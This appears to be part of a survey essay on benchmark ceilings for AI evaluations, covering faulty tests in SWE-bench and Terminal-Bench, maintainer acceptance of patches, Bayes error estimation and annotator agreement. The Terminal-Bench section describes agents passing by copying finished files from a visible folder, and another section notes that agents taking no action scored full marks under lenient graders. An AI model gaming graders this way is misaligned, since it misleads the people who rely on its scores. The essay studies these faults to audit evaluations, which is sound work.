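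Accepting wrong solutions raises an agent's score and rejecting correct ones lowers it, so the two faults can partly cancel out. Suppose the strengthened tests correctly show that the top agent produced correct and accepted solutions to 62.2% of the tasks. If the original tests also rejected one in ten correct solutions, the agent really solved about 69%. Its published score of 78.8% would then be too high, even though the benchmark's ceiling was only 90%. Dividing the score by that ceiling would give 88%, which is even further from 69%.

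Researchers can also test a grader by damaging a solution they know to be correct. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions to 106 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE. On 36 tasks, at least one of the incomplete solutions still received full marks. An agent that took no action also got full marks on 23 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines and banks, because the correct response left the customer database unchanged and the grader checked only the database. Across six benchmarks for AI agents, Zhang and colleagues found that official graders were sometimes too strict but more often too lenient.

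### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks in several programming languages. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter checked the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

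In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In the second, five engineers examined each task, and OpenAI investigated their disagreements. That review classified 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% comes from these two results.

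The ceiling is above 70% because "broken" also covers tasks whose tests are too lenient, which a perfect system passes. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, while the engineers chose it as the most common problem for 9.4%. Removing these tasks leaves 23.3% or 24.7% of the benchmark with faults that can cause correct work to be rejected. Even if the tests on those remaining tasks rejected every correct solution, the ceiling would be 75–77%.

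A strict test may also accept some correct solutions. If a perfect system passed a third of the tasks with such faults, the ceiling would rise to about 84%. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, and any faults in those tasks could lower the ceiling.

The top score at the time was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Apart from the lenient tasks, the agent-assisted review found about 170 tasks with faults that can reject correct work, and the engineers found about 180. The leading model must have passed at least 26 of the 170, or 36 of the 180. As with SWE-bench Verified, we can't tell from the totals whether the model remembered the fixes, guessed the requirements or solved tasks that were possible all along.

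### Whether maintainers would accept the work

Developers hold each other's code to a higher standard than passing the tests. In March 2026 METR published a study of how many passing solutions the people in charge of a project would accept. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. They did not know which patches came from a model. They decided whether to merge each patch into the project or ask for changes.

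Maintainers can disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all of these fixes years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this figure as the highest score the maintainers' decisions allow and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

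After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of these patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, so the rejection rate is not an estimate of how many passing patches are incorrect.

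The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models as often as good patches from people. But maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, since these are already in the projects' code. That would make the 68% baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

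METR doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Some newer benchmarks include maintainers' standards in the score. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes one in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The benchmark's grading criteria build on ones written by open-source maintainers, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. To interpret such a score, readers would need to know what share of accepted human fixes meet the same criteria, the counterpart to METR's 68%.

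### Terminal-Bench

The same faults occur when agents do more than repair code. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. According to *Every Benchmark is Broken* (jonathanpgabor), its developers spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had an AI agent try to cheat on all of them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still found 28 tasks that needed repair. They released the corrected version as Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran 19 combinations of model and software on both versions.

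Scores changed by up to 12 points, and some entries moved by as many as three places, but the order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80% after the team corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions. On another task it fell from 53% to 37%, because the grader had accepted wrong answers when a broken setup left it with no correct answer to compare against. The two weakest entries lost points overall. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so these entries had little to gain from tests that accept more correct work.

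The 28 did not include every known fault. Jonathanpgabor had used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for tasks with weak tests, then checked its findings by hand. In one task, an agent had to recover lost work from a project's history, but could pass by copying the finished files from a visible folder. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repairs this task but not another, in which the official solution breaks the instructions and still passes the tests.

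In 12 of the 28 tasks, the fault appeared because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or web page the task depends on. An agent benchmark's ceiling can therefore fall after release even if nobody edits the benchmark, and an old audit may no longer apply.

Time limits also lower scores. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one set of supporting software than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82% on version 2.0 and 92.1% with the repairs for version 2.1 and about four times as much time. Anthropic made both changes at once, so it's unclear how much of the ten-point gain came from the repairs.

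## Estimating the Bayes error from repeated labels

Correcting answer keys and tests doesn't help with items whose outcome is uncertain even to a perfect system. To estimate the ceiling on these items, researchers need to know how uncertain each one is, which they usually estimate by collecting several labels per item.

Suppose a test has two possible labels, "harmful" and "harmless", and let η (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that a given comment gets the label "harmful". The best system picks the likelier label, so its chance of being wrong is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The Bayes error is the average of this over all comments:

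Bayes error = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

where E stands for the average over inputs. If Bayes error is the only limit, the ceiling is one minus this figure.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses the formula directly to estimate the Bayes error, averaging the smaller of η and 1 − η over a sample of items. Here is the calculation for five comments.

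| Comment | η | Best answer | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Harmful | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Harmful | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Harmful | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | Harmless | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | Harmless | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.80, so the estimated Bayes error is 0.80/5, or 16%, and the ceiling is 84%. Half of the expected errors come from the third comment.

The calculation uses only the values of η, so it can be done without the comments or a trained model. A hospital could estimate the limit for a diagnosis from its doctors' stated confidence, without sharing patient records. If the values of η are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 1,000 items it has at least a 95% chance of being within 2.1 percentage points of the true figure.

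### Why a few votes give too low an estimate

Researchers can't observe η directly, so they usually substitute the share of *m* annotators who chose the label. This makes the estimated Bayes error too low on average. For the comment with η = 0.6, three independent annotators all agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives an estimate of 1/3. The expected estimate is therefore 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24, but the true value is 0.40. For a comment with η = 0.9, the expected estimate is 0.09 and the true value is 0.10.

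The estimate is too low because the formula always counts the minority vote as the error. When two of the three annotators choose the less likely label, it counts one vote as wrong instead of two. With a single annotator there is no minority, so the estimate is always zero.

| η | True value | Expected estimate, 3 votes | 10 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 37.7% | 44.4% |
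| 0.6 | 40% | 24% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Ten votes are plenty for a fairly clear item, but 50 are still not enough for an evenly balanced one. Ushio and colleagues prove a general version of this. The expected estimate is never too high, and for an item with probability η it is too low by at most the smaller of

η(1 − η) / (*m* × |2η − 1|)  and  √(π / 2*m*)

The first expression is small for clear items and halves when the number of votes doubles, but it grows without limit as η approaches one half. Near one half, the second expression applies instead, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*m*. With 50 votes, the shortfall is at most 0.2 percentage points at η = 0.9, 2.4 points at η = 0.6 and 17.7 points at η = 0.5.

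Since η is unknown, Ushio and colleagues also derive a limit that requires only an upper bound on the Bayes error, such as the error rate of an existing model. They apply it to CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs, with its ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. It has 10,000 test pictures with about 50 votes each, and the best model they cite has an error rate of 0.05%. The earlier limit from Ishida and colleagues, as Ushio and colleagues quote it, allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because a two-class Bayes error can't exceed 0.5. The new limit is 0.00276, about 200 times smaller. (The formula printed in Ishida and colleagues has a smaller constant and gives 0.415, so the improvement may be closer to 150-fold.)

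The new limit isn't informative in this example. If the Bayes error is at most 0.05%, a nonnegative estimate can be too low by at most 0.05 percentage points, whereas the new limit allows 0.276. With 50 votes per item, the new limit is tighter than this simple one only when the upper bound on the Bayes error is above about 2.5%. The item-by-item result is more useful because it shows that extra votes should go to the items where annotators are evenly split.

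When votes are scarce, one way to remove the bias is to learn whether η is above or below one half for each item, as Ishida and colleagues do. The analyst then always counts the votes for the less likely label, including when they are in the majority. This makes the estimate right on average, even with a single vote per item. The difficulty is finding someone who reliably knows which label is more likely.

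The other way is to add an estimate that errs in the opposite direction. The analyst predicts each annotator's vote from the majority of the others, breaking ties at random, and counts the wrong predictions. Since this is a prediction rule, its expected error rate can't be below the Bayes error. For η = 0.6 and three annotators, the expected error rate is 48%, so the two estimates bracket the true 40% between 24% and 48%.

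### When the votes describe a different task

More votes don't help if they come from a different labelling process than the answer key. In the first section's example, the voters saw only shrunken versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Their votes, published as CIFAR-10H, imply a Bayes error of 0.5% for telling animals from vehicles. Yet a Vision Transformer, a type of image-recognition network, has an error rate of only 0.05% on the original labels.

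Ishida and colleagues, who found the contradiction, first suspected that the network had overfitted to the test set. They tested it again on a version of that set without the pictures that duplicate training examples, and then on a newly collected test set. Its error rate rose slightly on the first and much more on the second, but stayed below the estimated Bayes error on both. Overfitting may therefore explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it.

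They then scored the network against one randomly drawn vote per picture and repeated this 20 times. If 80% of voters call a picture an animal, even a network that matches every original label is marked wrong on a fifth of the draws. The network's error rate under this scoring was equal to or slightly above the estimated Bayes error. The estimate had been a reasonable limit for predicting the voters' labels, and the mistake was comparing it with a score against other labels.

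Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shows the same thing on a larger scale. With all ten types of clothing, the votes imply a Bayes error of 28%, but the best published model has an error rate of 3.1% on the original labels. In *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, Jeong, Cardone and Dytso mention that overfitting to the test set and mistakes by non-expert voters could explain the gap. Overfitting would have to account for 25 percentage points, so a difference between the two labelling processes is more likely. Ishida and colleagues merged the clothes into two classes and scored a network against the votes. Its error rate was 3.9%, slightly above the estimated Bayes error of 3.5%.

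A milder mismatch arises when the answer key records a majority vote. If 60% of people would call a comment harmful, a system that answers "harmful" agrees with one randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, but with the majority of five annotators 68% of the time. The Bayes error on that comment is therefore 40% against single votes and 32% against the majority. An analyst should calculate the Bayes error for the kind of label the benchmark uses.

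### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

The available probabilities are often distorted versions of η, because they come from the wrong voters or from someone's subjective confidence. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating them isn't enough to fix this. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items given a probability of 0.7 are positive. Suppose half the pictures in a test are clearly cats and half are clearly dogs, so the Bayes error is zero. A predictor that gives every picture a 50% chance of being a cat is perfectly calibrated, but putting its probabilities into the formula gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%.

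If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the formula gives the error rate of a system that always picks the more probable label. Among items with a 0.7 probability of being positive, this system answers "positive" and is wrong 30% of the time, which matches the formula's value of 0.3 for each item. The result is therefore an upper bound on the Bayes error. It is a good estimate only if the probabilities use nearly all the relevant information in the input.

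Ushio and colleagues propose *isotonic calibration*, which needs a distorted score and one label from the right process for every item. It sorts the items by score, then replaces the scores with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the labels in squared error. Suppose the labels of five items, in order of score, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so both get a probability of 0.5, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The estimated Bayes error is (0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 20%.

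This is also the lowest error rate that any single cutoff on the scores would have on these labels, since every cutoff makes at least one mistake in five. The method therefore works when the scores rank the items in the true order of η, because some cutoff then separates the items with η above one half from those below it, and no classifier can do better than that. The scores can be much too cautious or too confident as long as the order is right. The constant predictor fails because it doesn't rank the items at all.

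Under this condition, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows. On a small test it tends to be too low, because the method in effect chooses the cutoff after seeing the labels. In simulations without other noise, Ushio and colleagues got estimates almost indistinguishable from the true error as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, calibrating the votes with the original labels brought the estimate down to a much more plausible level.

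Ishida and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for acceptance decisions at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They converted each paper's average review score into a probability of acceptance, calibrated against the conference's decisions, and estimated Bayes errors between 6.8% (for 2017) and 9.6% (for 2022). These figures measure how well the average score predicts the decision, and someone who also read the reviews might predict it better. Ushio and colleagues describe this Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer misjudges a paper, but the decisions used as labels may themselves be wrong.

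### Estimates from inputs and single labels

Most evaluations have only one label per item. If researchers have the inputs, they can still estimate the Bayes error by treating the labels of similar items as repeated labels of the same item.

The classic method is to give each item the label of its nearest neighbour, the most similar item in the rest of the data, and count how often this is wrong. With unlimited data, the neighbour is practically identical to the item and has the same η. The two labels are then like two independent votes, which differ with probability 2η(1 − η). Cover and Hart used this in 1967 to prove that the nearest-neighbour error rate *R* is at least the Bayes error and at most about twice as large. For *C* classes, their result gives the range

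*R* / (1 + √(1 − *CR*/(*C* − 1))) ≤ Bayes error ≤ *R*

If the nearest neighbour is wrong 18% of the time on a two-class task, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. The lower end is 0.18/(1 + √0.64), and the Bayes error is exactly 10% if every item has η equal to 0.9 or 0.1.

The same formula applies to a test with two independent votes per item. The annotators' disagreement rate replaces *R*, so disagreement on 18% of items also implies a Bayes error between 10% and 18%. This version needs only enough items to measure the disagreement rate, rather than unlimited data to find close neighbours.

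With real data, the nearest neighbour can be quite different from the item. Its label is then wrong for the item more often, and the supposed lower bound can be above the true Bayes error. The many alternatives include density estimators, which estimate how common each class is around each point. Another method links all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links between items of different classes.

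It is hard to test these methods on real data because nobody knows the right answer. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*, get around this by adding known amounts of noise. If they replace a share ρ of the labels with random ones, the Bayes error becomes

(1 − ρ) × original Bayes error + ρ(1 − 1/*C*)

Suppose the best model on a two-class task has an error rate of 4%, so the original Bayes error is between 0% and 4%. If Renggli and colleagues replace half the labels with random ones, the Bayes error must then be between 25% and 27%, so an estimator that returns 20% is wrong. They repeat this at many noise levels and penalise an estimator for how far its estimates fall outside the possible range. An estimator that always stays within the range scores 0, and random guessing scores 1.

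Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three image datasets and three text datasets. The nearest-neighbour methods gave the best lower bounds, but no estimator was best at both lower and upper bounds. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 0.03 for the lower bound and 0.15 for the upper. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they were worse, at 0.29 and 0.42. Even these scores overstate how well the estimators would do on a new dataset, because they come from the best settings for each method and dataset, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. A perfect score on Yelp reviews means little, since the best model there had an error rate of 27.8% and the range of possible values was very wide.

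Researchers can check estimation methods directly on simulated data, because they know the true Bayes error. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) ran 2,500 simulations for each of several two-class problems. They wanted 95% of the estimates to fall within a range less than five percentage points wide. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall, but to meet this target they needed at least 1,000 examples per class when each item was described by two numbers, and 2,500 when it was described by four. On the hardest problem, with 12 numbers per item and 2,500 examples per class, the best method's errors ranged from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

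Language models represent a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 items. The results may not carry over exactly, since Wheat and colleagues made every number informative, and a good text representation could place similar items close together. But there is little reason to expect these methods to measure a ceiling to within a point or two. A few repeated votes on a random sample of items would usually be better evidence.

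### More than two classes

With several classes, the best system again picks the most likely class, and its chance of being wrong is one minus that class's probability. If annotators would label an item A, B and C with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the best system has a 30% chance of being wrong on that item. Jeong and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by averaging this chance over all items, which gives the same estimator as before when there are two classes.

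The Bayes error depends heavily on how finely the test divides the classes. Estimated from the CIFAR-10 votes, it is 0.5% with two classes, 1.8% with three and 4.6% with all ten. Merging classes removes the confusion between them, since voters who can't tell a cat from a dog can still agree that the picture shows an animal. A ceiling estimated for a simplified version of a task therefore doesn't apply to the full version.

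With several classes, vote shares cause the same downward bias, because chance votes inflate the share of the most popular class. When there is only one label per item, Jeong and colleagues first average the labels of neighbouring items. In a simulation with four classes and each item described by two numbers, this gave accurate estimates once there were about 10,000 items. Another version of their method splits the data into groups and takes the median of the groups' estimates, so that a few badly corrupted labels can't distort the result.

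Their estimate for film ratings shows why the labels have to be votes or probabilities. To estimate the Bayes error for predicting whether someone likes a film, they rescaled ratings of 0.5 to 5 stars to run from 0 to 1 and got 31%. But a rescaled rating isn't a probability. If every viewer gave a film four stars, the rescaled rating would be 0.78 and the formula would give an error of 22%, although the viewers agree completely. The version with three classes avoids this problem because it sorts each rating into a low, middle or high group. It gives a Bayes error of about 40% for predicting the group from the film alone, which information about the viewer could reduce.

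### Where this applies to language models

Repeated labels are most useful when the answer key records people's choices. Many evaluations ask which of two responses a person would prefer. If 65% of the relevant people prefer the first, no model can predict a randomly chosen person's preference more than 65% of the time without knowing more about that person. The repeated labels have to come from the same population as the answer key and be collected under the same instructions. ChaosNLI, which Ushio and colleagues use, has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 items about how short texts relate to each other. Few language benchmarks have nearly as many labels per item.

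In content moderation, the Bayes error depends on what the label is supposed to record. If it records whether a typical user finds a comment offensive, variation between users is part of the task and contributes to the Bayes error. If it records whether the comment breaks a written policy, the policy may determine the answer, and some of the disagreement comes from annotators who misread the policy. The vote-based estimate would then be too high.

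Forecasting questions have real uncertainty but no repeated outcomes, since each question resolves only once. Analysts must rely on forecasters' probabilities, and even perfectly calibrated probabilities give only an upper bound on the Bayes error. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80% to each of 100 events. Anyone who therefore predicts that all 100 will happen will be wrong about 20 times, but a better-informed forecaster might know which events are unlikely to happen.

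The method doesn't work for factual questions. If 40% of people say that 91 is a prime number, the formula gives that question an error of 40% instead of zero, because the votes measure how many people don't know the answer. The votes also can't reveal a wrong answer key. If the annotators share the key author's misconception, they all vote the same way and the estimate is zero. For these questions, the ceiling has to come from an audit.

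### Model confidence as a substitute for votes

A model's stated probabilities are less expensive to collect than 50 human votes per item, but without correction they can make the Bayes error look too low. For example, a model that is 99% confident in every prediction gives an estimate of 1%, however often it is wrong. Ishida and colleagues trained a network on simulated data with one label per item and put its probabilities into the formula. Because the network was overconfident, the estimate tended to fall below the true Bayes error in three of their four setups.

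Calibrating the model's probabilities removes the overconfidence, but the estimate then approaches the model's own error rate. A model that is wrong on 12% of items would appear to have reached a ceiling of 88%, even if a better model could score 95%. Isotonic calibration has the same problem unless the model ranks the items correctly, and one label per item isn't enough to check the ranking. An analyst can check it by comparing the order of the model's probabilities with the order of the vote shares on a sample of items with many human votes.

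Asking a model the same question 50 times isn't equivalent to asking 50 annotators, because the spread of its answers depends on its training and on how much randomness the developer allows. If the developer turns the randomness off, the answers will be nearly identical and the estimated Bayes error will be close to zero, whatever the question. Using several models gives more variety, but their disagreements may not resemble those of the people whose labels are in the answer key.

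## Ceilings where people disagree, and claims of superhuman performance

The rate at which human labelers agree is not enough to establish a ceiling for models or to show that a model scoring above it is superhuman. Benchmark builders usually publish this rate when people label the same items differently. Many researchers treat it as the ceiling, and some call a score above it superhuman.

The simplest figure is *percentage agreement*, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, and luck matters more when one label is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa*, which the MMLU-Redux audit used, corrects for this:

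κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. In both cases in the table, two annotators label 100 comments and disagree on 20. Each annotator labels ten of those 20 "harmful".

| | Harmful comments common | Harmful comments rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "harmful" | 30 | 2 |
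| Both choose "harmless" | 50 | 78 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.05 |

In the first case, each annotator calls 40 comments harmful, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. In the second case, each calls only 12 harmful, and they rarely pick the same ones.

Kappa and accuracy are on different scales. If annotators agree with each other on 80% of the comments, a model that matches each of them on 80% does exactly as well as they do, but comparing its 80% with their kappa of 0.58 would make it look far ahead. Artstein warns in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that a single coefficient can also mask differences between annotators and between easy and hard items.

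### Why agreement does not cap a model's score

Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of two-option items and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A model that is right on 95% of items, with mistakes independent of theirs, matches one annotator's labels on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A perfect model matches them on 90%. Both models match an annotator more often than the other annotator does because they make fewer mistakes.

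When the key is one randomly chosen annotator's label, the lowest the ceiling can be is the rate at which two annotators agree. With disagreement on 18% of items, the Bayes error calculated earlier was between 10% and 18%, so the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. It is 82% only if people are either unanimous or evenly split on every item. Wherever they lean one way, a model can give the more popular answer and match the key more often than a second annotator would.

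The gap is wider when the key records a majority vote. If five annotators are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. The model that is right 95% of the time would score 94.2% against that key, 12 points above the rate at which any two of the annotators agree.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the belief that agreement between annotators caps machine performance. They found prominent language researchers asserting it, but neither they nor a professional literature search service found a source that established it. The search found six papers with 20 systems that had outscored the agreement between annotators, mostly on medical text. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median performance was 0.84. Because the search was for such cases, it doesn't show how common they are, and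 the papers often used different measures for agreement and performance. In one paper, on detecting lies in court, annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, so their low agreement is weak evidence of what a system could do.

Simulations avoid the problem of mixed measures. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who label items partly at random, with a probability that depends on a single number. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16. A simple model trained on both annotators' labels agreed with them at about 0.35, because it had learned to choose the more likely label every time.

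The researchers then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds, hid some relevant information from the model, or added randomness to its answers. The model still outperformed the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators used. Larger differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each threshold than the thresholds were to each other.

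The belief that human agreement caps model performance has probably survived because agreement does predict performance. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, the rank correlation between the two was 0.51. Older models also usually scored below human agreement. Treating agreement as a cap can waste money. Richie and colleagues give the example of a widely used set of word-similarity ratings, whose builders collected new data partly because models had reached human agreement on older sets. Those older sets may still have been able to separate better models from worse ones.

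### Low agreement as a warning

Low agreement is still a reason to look closely at the labels. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that when a classifier outperforms a reasonable simulation of a human, researchers can't conclude that it is actually better, because it may have learned noise in the dataset. In a case study on detecting controversial topics, the paper concludes that researchers can no longer use a common dataset to tell good methods apart with confidence.

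*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. It tested people and 13 models on the same 16 tasks. When two annotators sorted academic papers into groups, their groupings agreed no more than expected by chance. Measured against the papers' official subject categories, the annotators scored 49.2 and the best model 84.6. A paper on learning from sound and video could reasonably go under vision, audio or machine learning, so the model may have learned how the official categories are assigned. That is a real ability, but it doesn't show that the model understands the papers better than people do.

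The paper's other main example is weaker. On a set of emotion labels, the two annotators had a kappa of 0.39 and an accuracy of 45.8%, which the paper contrasts with 87.1% for the best model. But in its results table, 87.1% is that model's average over four English classification sets, so the gap on emotions alone may be different.

El Assadi and colleagues conclude that apparently superhuman scores often occur where agreement is lowest. In their own ranking tasks, however, the annotators agreed well and the best model still outscored them, 96.4 to 87.2. They also recommend repairing or dropping datasets with a kappa below 0.4, but a fixed cutoff needs more data than they had. Their published agreement figure for emotions corresponds to agreement on 25 of 48 items, which gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

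### Noise ceilings for ratings

Many tests compare a model's ratings with average human ratings, for example of how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. The usual score is the correlation between the two. Even a model that gave the whole population's average rating for every item would score below 1, because the test's human averages come from only a few people and so contain noise.

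Researchers estimate the noise by splitting or repeating the ratings. Suppose ten people rate every pair of sentences. The analyst divides them at random into two groups of five, averages the ratings within each group, and finds that the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.60. That is the *reliability* of an average of five ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it into the reliability of all ten:

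reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 1.20 / 1.60 = 0.75

Alternatively, the same ten people can rate everything again later, and the correlation between the two rounds is the reliability.

The noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, here √0.75, or 0.87. This treats each human average as a true value plus independent noise, with reliability being the share of the variance that comes from the true values. When two sets of averages are compared, the noise in each set multiplies their correlation by √0.75, which reduces it to 0.75. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so its correlation with the human averages is multiplied by √0.75 only once.

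The sentence-similarity results in *HUME* fit this pattern. Correlations between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. If the reference ratings had no noise, single annotators should correlate with them at the square roots of those values, 0.76 to 0.88. The reported human average on the English sets is 0.83. The best model reached 0.885, which is above the agreement between annotators but not above the ceiling set by noise in the ratings. The comparison is rough because these are rank correlations and the reference ratings contain some noise.

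Dividing a model's correlation with human ratings by the noise ceiling estimates how well it would correlate with noise-free ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.75, the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.87, and a correlation of 0.78 becomes 0.78/0.87, or 0.90. An analyst who forgets the square root and divides by 0.75 gets 1.04, and the model appears to have passed the human limit.

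Dividing a model's correlation by the correct ceiling can still give a misleading score. When reliability is 0.10, the ceiling is 0.32, and a correlation of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08 becomes 0.63 with a standard error of 0.25. An estimate that imprecise is compatible with almost anything from a very poor model to a perfect one. Repeat testing also counts people's stable biases as signal. If raters consistently judge longer sentences to be more similar, both rounds will contain that bias, and a model must reproduce it to reach 1.0. A high normalised score therefore means that the model predicts these people's ratings, which may be wrong.

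The square-root formula applies only to correlations. Dividing an accuracy or an acceptance rate by the corresponding human rate, as METR did with its maintainers' decisions, requires separate assumptions about which items people get wrong.

### Disagreement as error and as information

Averaging ratings or taking a majority vote treats disagreement as error. This is reasonable when the question has one answer and people sometimes make mistakes, since independent mistakes cancel out as the number of annotators grows. But if people hold different views, adding annotators only makes it more certain which view the majority holds.

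In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a widely used test where the official answer is doubtful. The premise is that most Pacific countries have very few women in parliament, and the hypothesis is that women are poorly represented in parliament. According to the answer key, the hypothesis follows. A reader who takes the hypothesis to be about parliaments in general could reasonably disagree, and would probably disagree again a month later.

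Asking the same annotators again helps separate random slips from stable differences. Suppose two annotators agree on 82% of items. If each matches their own earlier answers on only 82%, random slips can explain all the disagreement, but if each matches them on 98%, most of the disagreement is stable. A stable difference can still come from a misunderstanding of the instructions, so someone has to ask the annotators for their reasons.

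*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a way of scoring models. The method estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves, uses this to separate their stable opinions from noise, and compares each prediction with every annotator's stable opinion instead of the majority label. As a simplified example, suppose annotators give the opposite of their stable opinion 10% of the time, and 66% of the labels on a comment are "toxic". If *t* is the share of annotators whose stable opinion is "toxic", then 0.9*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) = 0.66, so *t* is 70%. A model that answers "toxic" gets full credit against the majority label but matches only 70% of the stable opinions.

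On a comment toxicity task, the method lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.95 to 0.73. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI presents this drop as a reason why automated moderation can do very well on technical tests and still leave many people dissatisfied.

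Even the best possible model would score below 1 on this measure, because no single answer can match people who hold opposite opinions. Readers need an estimate of that best score before they can tell how much of the gap between 0.73 and 1 is due to the model's errors.

Averaging annotators' labels can also hide the views of the people those labels are meant to protect. Suppose a tenth of the annotators belong to the group that a comment is about. If 80% of them and 20% of the other annotators find it offensive, only 26% of all annotators do, and the majority label is "inoffensive". Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts individual annotators' ratings and the group that a text targets, then combines the two to predict how members of that group would rate it. It improved on the baseline by 22% at predicting individual ratings and by 33% at predicting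 how much ratings vary among annotators. Gordon (2022) proposes *jury learning*, in which the developer states which people determine the system's answer and in what proportions. This makes the developer's choice visible, but doesn't settle whose opinion should count.

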